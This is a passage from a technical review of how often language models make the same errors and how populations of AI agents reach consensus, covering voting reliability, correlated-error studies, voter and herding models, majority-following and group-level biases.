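Patel and colleagues put p − T in the numerator instead, which gives 1−ρ, the required probability that the agents err independently. They then treat this figure, which is close to 1, as the amount of correlation the system can tolerate.

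With the correct formula, 11 agents miss the target even when they are independent, so they also miss it at any positive correlation. Thirteen agents meet it if ρ is at most about 0.00005. Even with an unlimited number of agents, ρ would have to be below 0.00007, because shared failures alone cause errors at a rate of ρp.

Patel and colleagues report much higher correlations among their own agents. The correlation was 0.42 at first, 0.18 after they varied the randomness of the answers, and about 0.08 when they used different families of models. They describe the last figure as well below the tolerance threshold, but in their formula it gives about 4,000 errors per million. That is a twelfth of a single agent's error rate, so voting among different models would be well worth doing, but it is more than 1,000 times the target.

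The exact figure depends on how the agents fail together. For 13 agents with a ρ of 0.08, the beta-binomial gives about 1,900 errors per million, less than half as many but still far too many. The beta-binomial can also give a higher error rate than the paper's formula, even though Patel and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit. For 1,000 agents with a ρ of 0.3, the formula gives 1.5% and the beta-binomial gives 1.9%.

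The paper's headline result of 3.4 errors per million doesn't support the claim because, according to the appendix, the error rates come directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independent agents. Patel and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that voting can't correct errors that all the agents share, but their calculation of the tolerable correlation leads to the opposite conclusion.

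## How often do today's language models fail together?

Language models that never communicate still tend to miss the same questions and choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, and 349 on a similar leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models both missed a question on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. When accurate models erred together, they chose the same wrong answer more often than less accurate ones did, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*,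 found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

Majority voting does little to correct errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

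### Problems that every model misses

Sometimes every model in a large pool gets the same question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on about 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong, often but not always with the same answer. The largest recent test, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 missed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers, including voting, could have scored above 94.8%.

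The study compared the share of problems that all 67 models failed with the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. A Gaussian copula in which the models' hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.78 predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of problems, or about seven. The observed share was 2.5 times as high. Fitting a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

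Pairwise correlation can understate joint failure because it describes only two models at a time. Suppose every model in two groups is wrong on 20% of questions. In the first group, every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and errors on the rest are independent. In the second, errors follow a beta-binomial distribution with the same ρ of 0.21. Any two models are both wrong on 7.4% of questions in either group, so comparing pairs cannot distinguish the groups. But with ten models per group, all ten are wrong on 5% of questions in the first group and 0.2% in the second. With 67 models, the figures are 5% and about 0.001%.

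The 67 models behaved somewhat like the group with impossible questions. When the study drew random subsets of them, the copula was accurate for pairs, as it must be, but its predictions fell further short as the subsets grew. The size of the shortfall also depends on which correlation is used. The ordinary correlation between the models' errors was 0.53, and using it in the copula instead of the correct 0.78 makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. An earlier version of the study made this mistake.

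Seventeen problems is a small count, so the 95% interval for the rate of joint failure is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The grading may also have inflated this rate. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on the study's problems, although leading models had been scoring above 95% on MATH-500 since early 2025. The study's software compared each final answer with a reference answer, and if it rejected one model's correct answer because of how it was written, it could have rejected every model's correct answer for the same reason.

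Grading of that kind can't explain every case. In a separate test, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems, which the study graded by running the code. The study also used questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. When the questions were multiple choice, at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded, they all failed the same 10 of 79. The difference must be partly luck, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and at least one of 52 models will usually guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests, which supply much of the evidence on correlated errors, may therefore hide how often every model lacks the answer.

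### Thirty estimates from one model

Fermi estimation means working out a rough value for a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. It suits the study of shared errors because estimates can be too high or too low, so their errors could cancel out in an average. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open-weight models. Each model answered each question about 350 times, so the researchers could split each answer's error, measured in orders of magnitude, into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average.

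With the average error subtracted, the errors of two copies working on the same question were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average error accounted for about 91% of the variance, so the copies mostly made the same error. If a model's answers to a question average ten times too high, the average of thirty copies will also be about ten times too high.

Thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Correlation limits how much averaging can reduce variance, and thirty copies came close to that limit. Averaging their answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had been scattered around the true value, averaging would have removed 74% to 79% of the error.

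Different models also erred in the same direction on the same questions. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.827, but a few questions with extreme answers inflate this figure, since the true values run from 10<sup>−29</sup> to 10<sup>90</sup>. Robust methods, which limit the influence of those questions, give 0.64 to 0.67. All the models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. Removing this common trend hardly changed the robust correlations, so the models must share more specific errors too.

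Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say what causes these shared errors. Similar training text or badly constructed questions could both contribute. They checked for wrong reference answers and flagged 5.5% of the questions, but dropping these changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models.

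### Better models with the same blind spots

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested stronger models on *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe or intend. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. In their version, each of four players secretly follows one of two conventions. Under convention A, a hint about colour means "play this card" and a hint about number means "keep it". Convention B reverses these meanings. The models read transcripts of the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player followed.

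Three copies of a model then stood in for a player's three teammates, each generating its answer separately. If at least one copy infers the player's convention correctly, it can still give a useful hint, so the team is worst off when all three are wrong. The table covers players who had received a hint, which is the only evidence of their convention.

| Model | Accuracy of one copy | All three copies wrong | Expected if independent |
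|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% |

A single copy of Opus 5.5 makes errors almost two-thirds less often than a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini, but the rate at which all three copies fail is lower by less than half. When one Opus copy misread a player, the other three copies in the sample did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

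This can happen because a model may improve mainly on questions where it was unsure. Suppose a model is always wrong on 5% of questions, wrong half the time on another 40%, and right on the rest. One copy is wrong 25% of the time, and three copies are all wrong 10% of the time. If a new version gets the 40% right but still fails on the 5%, both rates become 5%. The error rate has fallen by four-fifths but the joint failure rate by only half, and extra copies no longer help because they all fail on the same questions.

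People fail together too. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people judging the emotion in a video clip were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent errors would predict, and three people labelling the same small image were all wrong 39 times as often. People can fail together without being copies of one another, because some images are hard to recognise.

### Hard questions or shared flaws?

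All the results so far are open to the objection that models may fail together only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each have an error rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. But if neither model misses any of the easy half of the questions, and each independently misses 40% of the hard half, both will be wrong on 8%. That gives a ρ of 0.25, even though the models have no weakness in common except that both do worse on the hard questions.

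*Item-response models*, which psychologists developed for educational tests, try to separate difficulty from other causes. They estimate an ability θ<sub>j</sub> for each model j and two numbers for each question i: d<sub>i</sub>, which is higher for easier questions, and a<sub>i</sub>, which is higher for questions that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. The probability of a correct answer is

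Φ(a<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub> + d<sub>i</sub>),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Researchers fit these numbers to all the answers at once, subtract the predicted probability from each actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not), and correlate what is left. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more than ability and difficulty would predict.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this to the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Most pairs of language models had a clearly positive excess correlation when the statistical model left out difficulty. Including difficulty shrank the excess sharply and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

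The models may still have flaws in common. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a difficult item, though many people would call it a shared misconception. The difficulty estimates also come from the same models whose similarity is being tested. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the excess correlation will disappear.

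When Jo and colleagues fitted the statistical model to OpenAI's systems alone, those systems appeared almost independent of one another. The excess correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which could answer some of the "hard" questions. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible model of hidden factors can make any pattern of errors look independent. Analysts therefore have to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement not to count as excess correlation.

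Some correlation survives the adjustment. In the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that lined up with who had built them and from what, rather than with their overall accuracy or the subjects they were good at. This points to shared origins. The HELM results are ambiguous, because the models may be too similar for comparisons between them to show what they share.

The Hanabi experiment separates shared difficulty from model-specific failure more precisely. Over all players, including those who had received no hint, three copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 18.6 times as often as independent copies would. An item-response model with only difficulty and accuracy predicts 11.2 times as often, which leaves a factor of 1.66 specific to Opus. The factor was 1.37 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1.19 for Sonnet 4.5, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini had no excess. Shared difficulty explains most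 of the joint failure, but the model-specific part was larger for more accurate models. The difficulty estimates came from the same five models, so any flaw common to all five would count as difficulty.

Changing a question without changing its difficulty can expose a flaw more directly. When a player had received no hint, the transcript contained no evidence either way, but the models usually answered "A", the convention listed first in the prompt. Opus did so 89% of the time. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of A and B, the models still mostly answered "A". The models had to guess because they lacked evidence, but that doesn't explain why they mostly guessed the same label.

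A second model can catch errors peculiar to the first, but it can't help with questions that are too hard for both. When Beaumaster and Schrater gave each observer a different Claude model, the joint failures beyond those expected from shared difficulty almost disappeared, but all three observers still misread 7.5% of the players who had received a hint.

### Does a different family or maker help?

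Across the studies, two different models fail together less often than two copies of one model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. In the Fermi study, single answers correlated at 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. The results differ on whether choosing a model from another family or company also helps.

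Kim and colleagues found that on the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture. On HELM, a shared company added only 2 points. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* also found a small difference. Its average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 within and 0.38 across on a harder set. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between families.

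*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent did part of a task and then handed it to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened this association, but choosing that model from a different company did not weaken it further. Because the agents interacted, the 90% may include cases in which a bad handover caused the second failure.

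A lower correlation may not even reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√[p<sub>1</sub>(1−p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1−p<sub>2</sub>)].

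When the models' verdicts were read from internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a cross-family pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the activations, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

The formula shows that a less accurate replacement can cancel the advantage of mixing model families. If two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, the share that both accept is 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, so that ρ falls to 0.26, lowers this share to 8.2%. If the replacement accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, with ρ still at 0.26, the share is 9.8% again.

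Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both had missed, while Gorbett and colleagues counted how often both models erred at all. The maker's name is also only a rough guide to a model's origins. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both had missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

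Another approach is to measure how alike two models are from the text they produce. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program. If two answers, x and y, have much structure in common, the program can store them together in little more space than it needs for one. With C for compressed length, the distance between them is

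[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in each answer and repeated the calculation, to subtract whatever came from length and choice of characters alone. They call the remainder *inferred generative-process diversity* because they take it as a sign of how differently two models produce their answers.

They compared this score with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. To avoid penalising a pair for choosing wrong options that tempt many models, they compared its rate of shared wrong answers with the rate among the other 36 models. Pairs with more diverse text shared fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. The relationship is weak, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, and it halved when they used a stronger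 tool to compare meanings. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once they held the score fixed.

Diversity can help in choosing a group of models, even though it is a weak signal. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five from 38 models, which came from 20 providers, and took the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups with similarly accurate members. They suspect the gain is small partly because the 38 models offer so little diversity.

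## Do AI agents copy one another as the voter model assumes?

In the voter model, an agent's chance of switching equals the share of agents that disagree with it. Most language models that researchers have tested depart from this rule in two ways when they can see one another's answers. They follow a majority more often than the rule predicts, and they adopt some answers more readily than others. Both change which answer wins and how often that answer is wrong.

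### Proportional copying and majority following

Suppose an agent sees that 60 of 100 others hold A. If it copies proportionally, as in the voter model, it chooses A 60% of the time. If it strictly follows the majority, it always chooses A. An S-shaped rule lies between the two. Under such a rule, the agent might choose A 77% of the time when 60 others hold it and 95% of the time when 75 do.

Hisakado and Mori's *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* shows why this difference matters when one answer is right. In their model, voters choose one after another and can see the earlier votes. A fraction p are herders, and the rest are independents, who vote for the right answer with probability q regardless of the earlier votes. They call herders "analog" if they copy in proportion to the earlier votes and "digital" if they follow the majority.

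With analog herders, the right answer always ends up ahead if the probability q that an independent voter chooses it is above one half. On average, the herders reproduce the existing shares, while the independents' votes move the overall share of right votes toward q. Herding only slows this down. If 80% of voters are herders, halving the typical distance from q takes about 32 times as many votes, compared with four times as many if everyone votes independently.

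Digital herders can lock in an error. Once the wrong answer is ahead, they all vote for it, and the only right votes come from independents, who supply a share (1−p)q. If that is less than half, the wrong answer stays ahead. This is possible when p exceeds

p<sub>c</sub> = 1 − 1/(2q).

If the independents are right 95% of the time, p<sub>c</sub> is about 47%. With fewer herders than that, the right answer always wins in the long run. With 80% herders, the wrong answer wins in 35% of runs, and 81% of the votes in those runs are wrong. The error rate averaged over many runs is 29%, compared with 5% under proportional copying. Most of the added error comes from the start of a run, because a herder that sees a tie or no votes chooses at random.

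A wrong majority is temporary if herders see only recent votes. In *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model*, Hisakado and Mori let herders see only the last r votes, so a run of right votes from independents can eventually reverse a wrong majority. They simulated a population in which half the voters were herders and the other half were independents who were right 60% of the time. The average share of right votes reached about 80% after 100,000 votes when herders saw only the last 51, but stayed at about 60% when they saw every earlier vote. The wait for a reversal grows exponentially with r, so agents that read a long history can still stay wrong for a very long time.

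The same paper connects these rules to earlier models. Analog herders with a limited view produce the beta-binomial distribution of Kirman's ant model. In the pair's experiments, people's behavior fell between analog and digital herding, on an S-shaped curve.

### The majority force

Language models follow a similar curve. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. At each step, the program picked one agent, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked it which opinion to support. The opinions were meaningless letters, k and z, because the models strongly favored some words over others, such as "yes" over "no". The agents had no memory and did not see their own current opinion.

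Let m be the average opinion, counting A as +1 and B as −1, so that m is 0 at an even split and 0.2 when 60% hold A. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing A was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β is the *majority force*. At β = 0, the agent tosses a coin, and as β grows, the rule approaches strict majority following. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which acted as a mild contrarian when the majority was small. The table shows how often an agent chooses A under each rule.

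| Rule | 60% hold A | 75% hold A | 90% hold A | All hold A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (voter model) | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| β = 0.8 | 58% | 69% | 78% | 83% |
| β = 1.5 | 65% | 82% | 92% | 95% |
| β = 3 | 77% | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Strict majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To see what a population of such agents does, consider one update. An agent picked at random has an average opinion of m before the update and P − (1−P) = tanh(βm) after it. If time is measured in updates per agent, m therefore changes on average at the rate

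dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

In the voter model, the average opinion after the update is also m, so the rate is zero and only chance moves the population. Here, m has a steady drift, which stops only where m = tanh(βm). For small m, tanh(βm) is about βm, so the rate is about (β−1)m. A small lead therefore shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

With β = 0.8, the only solution of m = tanh(βm) is m = 0, an even split. A 60–40 lead halves roughly every 3.5 updates per agent until the population is close to that split. With β = 1.5, the solutions are 0 and ±0.859. The even split is now unstable, and a 60–40 lead typically grows until about 93% of the agents hold A. The lead stops growing there because some agents still choose B by chance. Even an agent that sees unanimous support for A chooses B about 5% of the time, so the population can leave unanimity, which is impossible in the voter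 model.

Unanimity therefore requires a stronger majority force β than a lasting majority. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent dissents with probability of about e<sup>−2β</sup>, so N agents include about Ne<sup>−2β</sup> dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. According to De Marzo and colleagues, the time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of N above this second threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold will in practice never agree completely.

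### Was there a limit on group size?

For most of these models, β fell as the list of other agents grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues defined the critical group size as the point where β drops to ½ ln N. They put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They compare this size to the limit of about 200 people often proposed for informal human groups.

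These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The reason for the limit still matters because it affects whether newer agents will have one too. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models, most of them newer. All of them recognised a 75–25 majority in a list of any length. Some models responded less to a weak majority, such as 52–48, as the list grew. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities at every length tested, and β for a DeepSeek model stayed at about 1.9.

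Itkin concludes that the critical size reflects how well a model detects a weak majority in a long list. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion, its β stopped falling. But GPT-4o also did well at every length when Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common. De Marzo and colleagues had also found that list length made little difference in simple counting tasks. GPT-4o could apparently find the majority when asked to, but did so less reliably when asked for its own opinion. If so, a small change to the instructions could remove the limit.

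Itkin defines the critical size as the population size at which β = 1, the threshold for a lasting majority, so the estimate for GPT-4o is about 900 instead of 80. Having no critical size under this definition does not guarantee unanimity. If β stays at 1.9, a population of any size can keep a majority of about 97%, but one with more than roughly 45 agents will rarely be unanimous.

### When agents prefer one answer

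Meaningless letters remove most of a model's preferences, but real questions don't. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), nine models chose between 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social. The responses fitted the same curve with one more number, a bias b:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m+b)] + 1}.

The bias acts like an addition to the majority the agent sees. If β is 3 and b is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 77% of the time, and it is equally likely to choose A or B only when B leads 60 to 40.

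A group of such agents usually goes to A if it starts evenly split. Solving m = tanh[3(m+0.2)] gives a tipping point at m = −0.305, where about 65% of the agents hold B. If B starts with more than that, the group is drawn to a state in which about 99% hold B, although every agent would favour A if it saw an even split. This state exists only if the size of the bias is below

√(1−1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1−1/β),

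which is 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3. The more strongly agents conform, the larger the preference a majority can override.

The simulations behaved this way. When 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to the first. When 70% started with the second, some runs ended on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all runs ended on the second. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always moved to renewable energy, whatever the starting majority. Groups of Gemma agents could settle against their own preference on more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

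Under this rule, committed agents also have a different effect than in the voter model, where a single one eventually converts everyone. A group that conforms strongly resists a few committed agents almost indefinitely, but abruptly adopts their opinion when there are enough of them. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to the 50 Gemma agents and later removed them, the group kept its new opinion. For some pairs, fewer than 10% were enough to convert the group.

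The design probably exaggerates conformity. The agents saw a list of names and opinions with no arguments, and had to reply with only one opinion. Several of the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. An agent with its own evidence, or time to work through the question, might give the majority less weight.

### Biases that appear only in groups

A group can also favour an answer that its members show no preference for when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played the naming game, in which paired agents try to produce the same word. The words were single letters, and each agent again remembered only its last five meetings. The prompt did not mention a wider population. With ten letters to choose from, groups running on three of the four models agreed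 on one within about 15 rounds.

Some letters won much more often than others, although equivalent letters should have won equally often. This happened even with Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose first choices showed no detectable preference. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters and followed the agents' first few meetings. Agents nearly always kept their letter after matching a partner and switched after failing to match. Their first two choices were balanced, but by the third, they responded differently to the same history when the two letters were swapped. After one sequence of two failed meetings, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same sequence with M and Q swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

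A test of a single agent with an empty memory can't reveal this kind of bias, because the bias lies in how the agent responds to others' choices. In voter-model terms, the agents copy one letter more readily than the other. Such tests can also miss a slight initial preference. In the two-letter case, the first choices leaned one way, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.11).

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the experiment to 11 pairs of words and ran it with Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models. They simulated large groups using probabilities extracted from the models. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created one where there was none. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six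 or more tended to settle on "gay". The word a group settled on also depended on the model. Qwen and Phi groups chose "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his", although single agents of all four models behaved almost identically.

The outcome was more predictable in larger groups of AI agents, whereas in the voter model the chance that an answer takes over depends on its starting share and not on the number of agents. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases, large Llama groups never agreed.

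Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the effect of size with a model in which each agent holds a probability for each word. A speaker draws one word from its probabilities, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way toward it. If α is 1, this becomes the voter model. Now suppose that speakers favour A slightly, so that the odds of their saying it are multiplied by e<sup>s</sup>. Starting from an even split, the chance that A wins is roughly

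1/(1 + e<sup>−Ns/α</sup>).

With s = 0.01, an evenly divided speaker says A 50.25% of the time. If α is 0.2, this preference gives A about a 60% chance of winning among eight agents, 98% among 80 and near certainty among 800. Chance matters less in a large group because each message moves the average only slightly and in a random direction, while the preference always favors A. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", either word could win among eight agents, but "Cat" always won among 800.

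In Tanaka's experiments with meaningless labels and no reward for agreeing, the number of interactions that GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents needed to reach consensus grew roughly with the square of the number of agents, as it does in the voter model. The voter model is therefore a reasonable guide to small groups that have no real preference, where the outcome is close to random.

### Whose convention wins?

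A population of different models tends to adopt the answer of the most capable one, even if no answer is better than another. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, put large, medium and small models from the same family into groups of 24 agents, eight of each size. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and its agents started with 20 copies of that label in memory. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory, dropping the oldest entry.

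In all seven families tested, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's. When two models competed with two labels, the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the trials in the four families tested. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, which is too even to show a clear winner.

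Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly each model repeats the majority of its own memory, which they measure as an *assertion strength*, w. An agent with w = 0 says each label as often as it appears in its memory, which is proportional copying. The three Gemma 4 models had values of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest to smallest. In their theory, if a share x of what the agents say is label A and the rest is label B, x changes at a rate of

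x(1−x)[w<sub>A</sub>x − w<sub>B</sub>(1−x)],

where w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> belong to the models that introduced the labels. Label A grows if x is above w<sub>B</sub>/(w<sub>A</sub>+w<sub>B</sub>). For the largest and smallest Gemma models, that threshold is 42%, so the larger model's label would tend to win from an even start. Its agents also hear the other label and store it, but they go on saying their own for longer, and the smaller model's agents meanwhile fill their memories with it.

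The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the result. The researchers estimated w from the same runs whose outcomes it is meant to explain, so some agreement is unsurprising. They offer only a conjecture for why larger models have higher values of w, which is that these models are better at picking up patterns in the text they are given. Nobody has yet shown that a separate test of each model could predict the winner.

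A stronger model can have more influence over people too. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and LLM agents met in random pairs for 40 rounds and tried to describe an abstract shape in the same way. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, they moved toward the people's descriptions, and agreement was 8% stronger than in groups of people alone. At 33.3%, it was 23% weaker. At 75%, it was strong again, but people had adopted the agents' style of description, using words such as "triangle" and "square" instead of "rabbit" and "sit". When Chen and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one in groups with 33.3% agents, the agents had less influence and agreement recovered.

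The agents in that experiment had an advantage that didn't come from copying, because their descriptions were already much more alike than the people's before anyone had interacted. A person who met several agents in turn therefore heard much the same description from each.

### From a small lead to unanimity

When agents follow the majority, an answer's chance of taking over no longer equals its starting share, as it does in the voter model. The table compares the voter model with the S-shaped rule for 100 agents without a preference. It uses β = 3.75, a value at which the theory closely matched how long groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree.

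| Agents that start with the wrong answer | Voter model | β = 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | practically 0 |
| 45 | 45% | 5% |
| 55 | 55% | 95% |
| 60 | 60% | 99.9% |

In larger groups, an even smaller percentage lead can decide the outcome. A 51% to 49% split among 10,000 agents does so more reliably than a 55% to 45% split among 100.

This makes following the majority safer than proportional copying when errors are independent and rare. If each agent starts with a 5% chance of being wrong, a group that follows the majority almost always corrects the few wrong agents, whereas in the voter model the whole group would end up wrong 5% of the time.

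But copies of one model don't make errors independently. For 1,000 agents with a 5% error rate and a correlation between errors (ρ) of 0.3, the beta-binomial gave a 1.9% chance that more than half are wrong at the start. If the agents then follow the majority, that chance barely changes, but the wrong majorities become nearly unanimous.

A shared preference can make matters worse because it moves the tipping point away from one half. In the example with β = 3 and b = 0.2, the favoured answer takes over once its starting share reaches about 35%. If that answer is wrong, communication can lead a group to adopt it even when nearly two-thirds of the agents were right at the start.

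## Does it matter which agents talk to which?

Most of the experiments described so far let any agent meet or see any other. When agents can talk only to certain others, the network mainly affects how quickly they agree and how easily a committed minority can overturn their choice. It less often changes which answer wins, because that depends mostly on the biases of the model the agents run on.

### Uneven and sparse networks

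In a well-mixed population, Kirman's model enters the bimodal phase when a/h, the ratio of spontaneous changes to copying, falls below 1/N. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2016), in *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, found that on a network the threshold is roughly

a/h = (1/N)(1 + σ²/μ₁²),

where μ₁ is the average number of contacts and σ² is the variance in that number. If everyone has equally many contacts, the threshold is still 1/N. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, of whom 100 have 100 contacts and the rest have five, it is 3.5 times higher. If each agent looks at another once a day, the population is bimodal when agents change their minds on their own less than once every 2,840 days, instead of once every 10,000. The others copy the few well-connected agents so often that the population swings like one of 2,840 agents. The same adjusted size sets the time to consensus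 in Sood and Redner's formula.

This method keeps each agent's number of contacts but ignores who they are, so it misses the tendency of linked agents to agree. A *pair approximation* accounts for this tendency by also tracking the number of links between agents that disagree. For example, if an agent disagrees with three of its four contacts and then switches, it now disagrees with only one, so the number of such links falls by two. To keep the calculation manageable, the approximation assumes that an agent's contacts disagree with it independently of one another.

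Peralta, Carro and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic pair approximation treatment of the noisy voter model*, used the pair approximation to derive a threshold with a further factor of (μ₁−2)/(μ₁−1), where μ₁ is the average number of contacts. The factor is 2/3 when agents have four contacts on average and close to 1 when they have many. An agent with few contacts is more likely to copy one that already agrees with it, so copying changes fewer opinions. In simulations of 2,500 agents with an average of four contacts, the pair approximation was more accurate than the earlier method on random networks, whether contacts were spread evenly or unevenly among agents. It failed on a line and a grid, where agents that agree form growing blocks.

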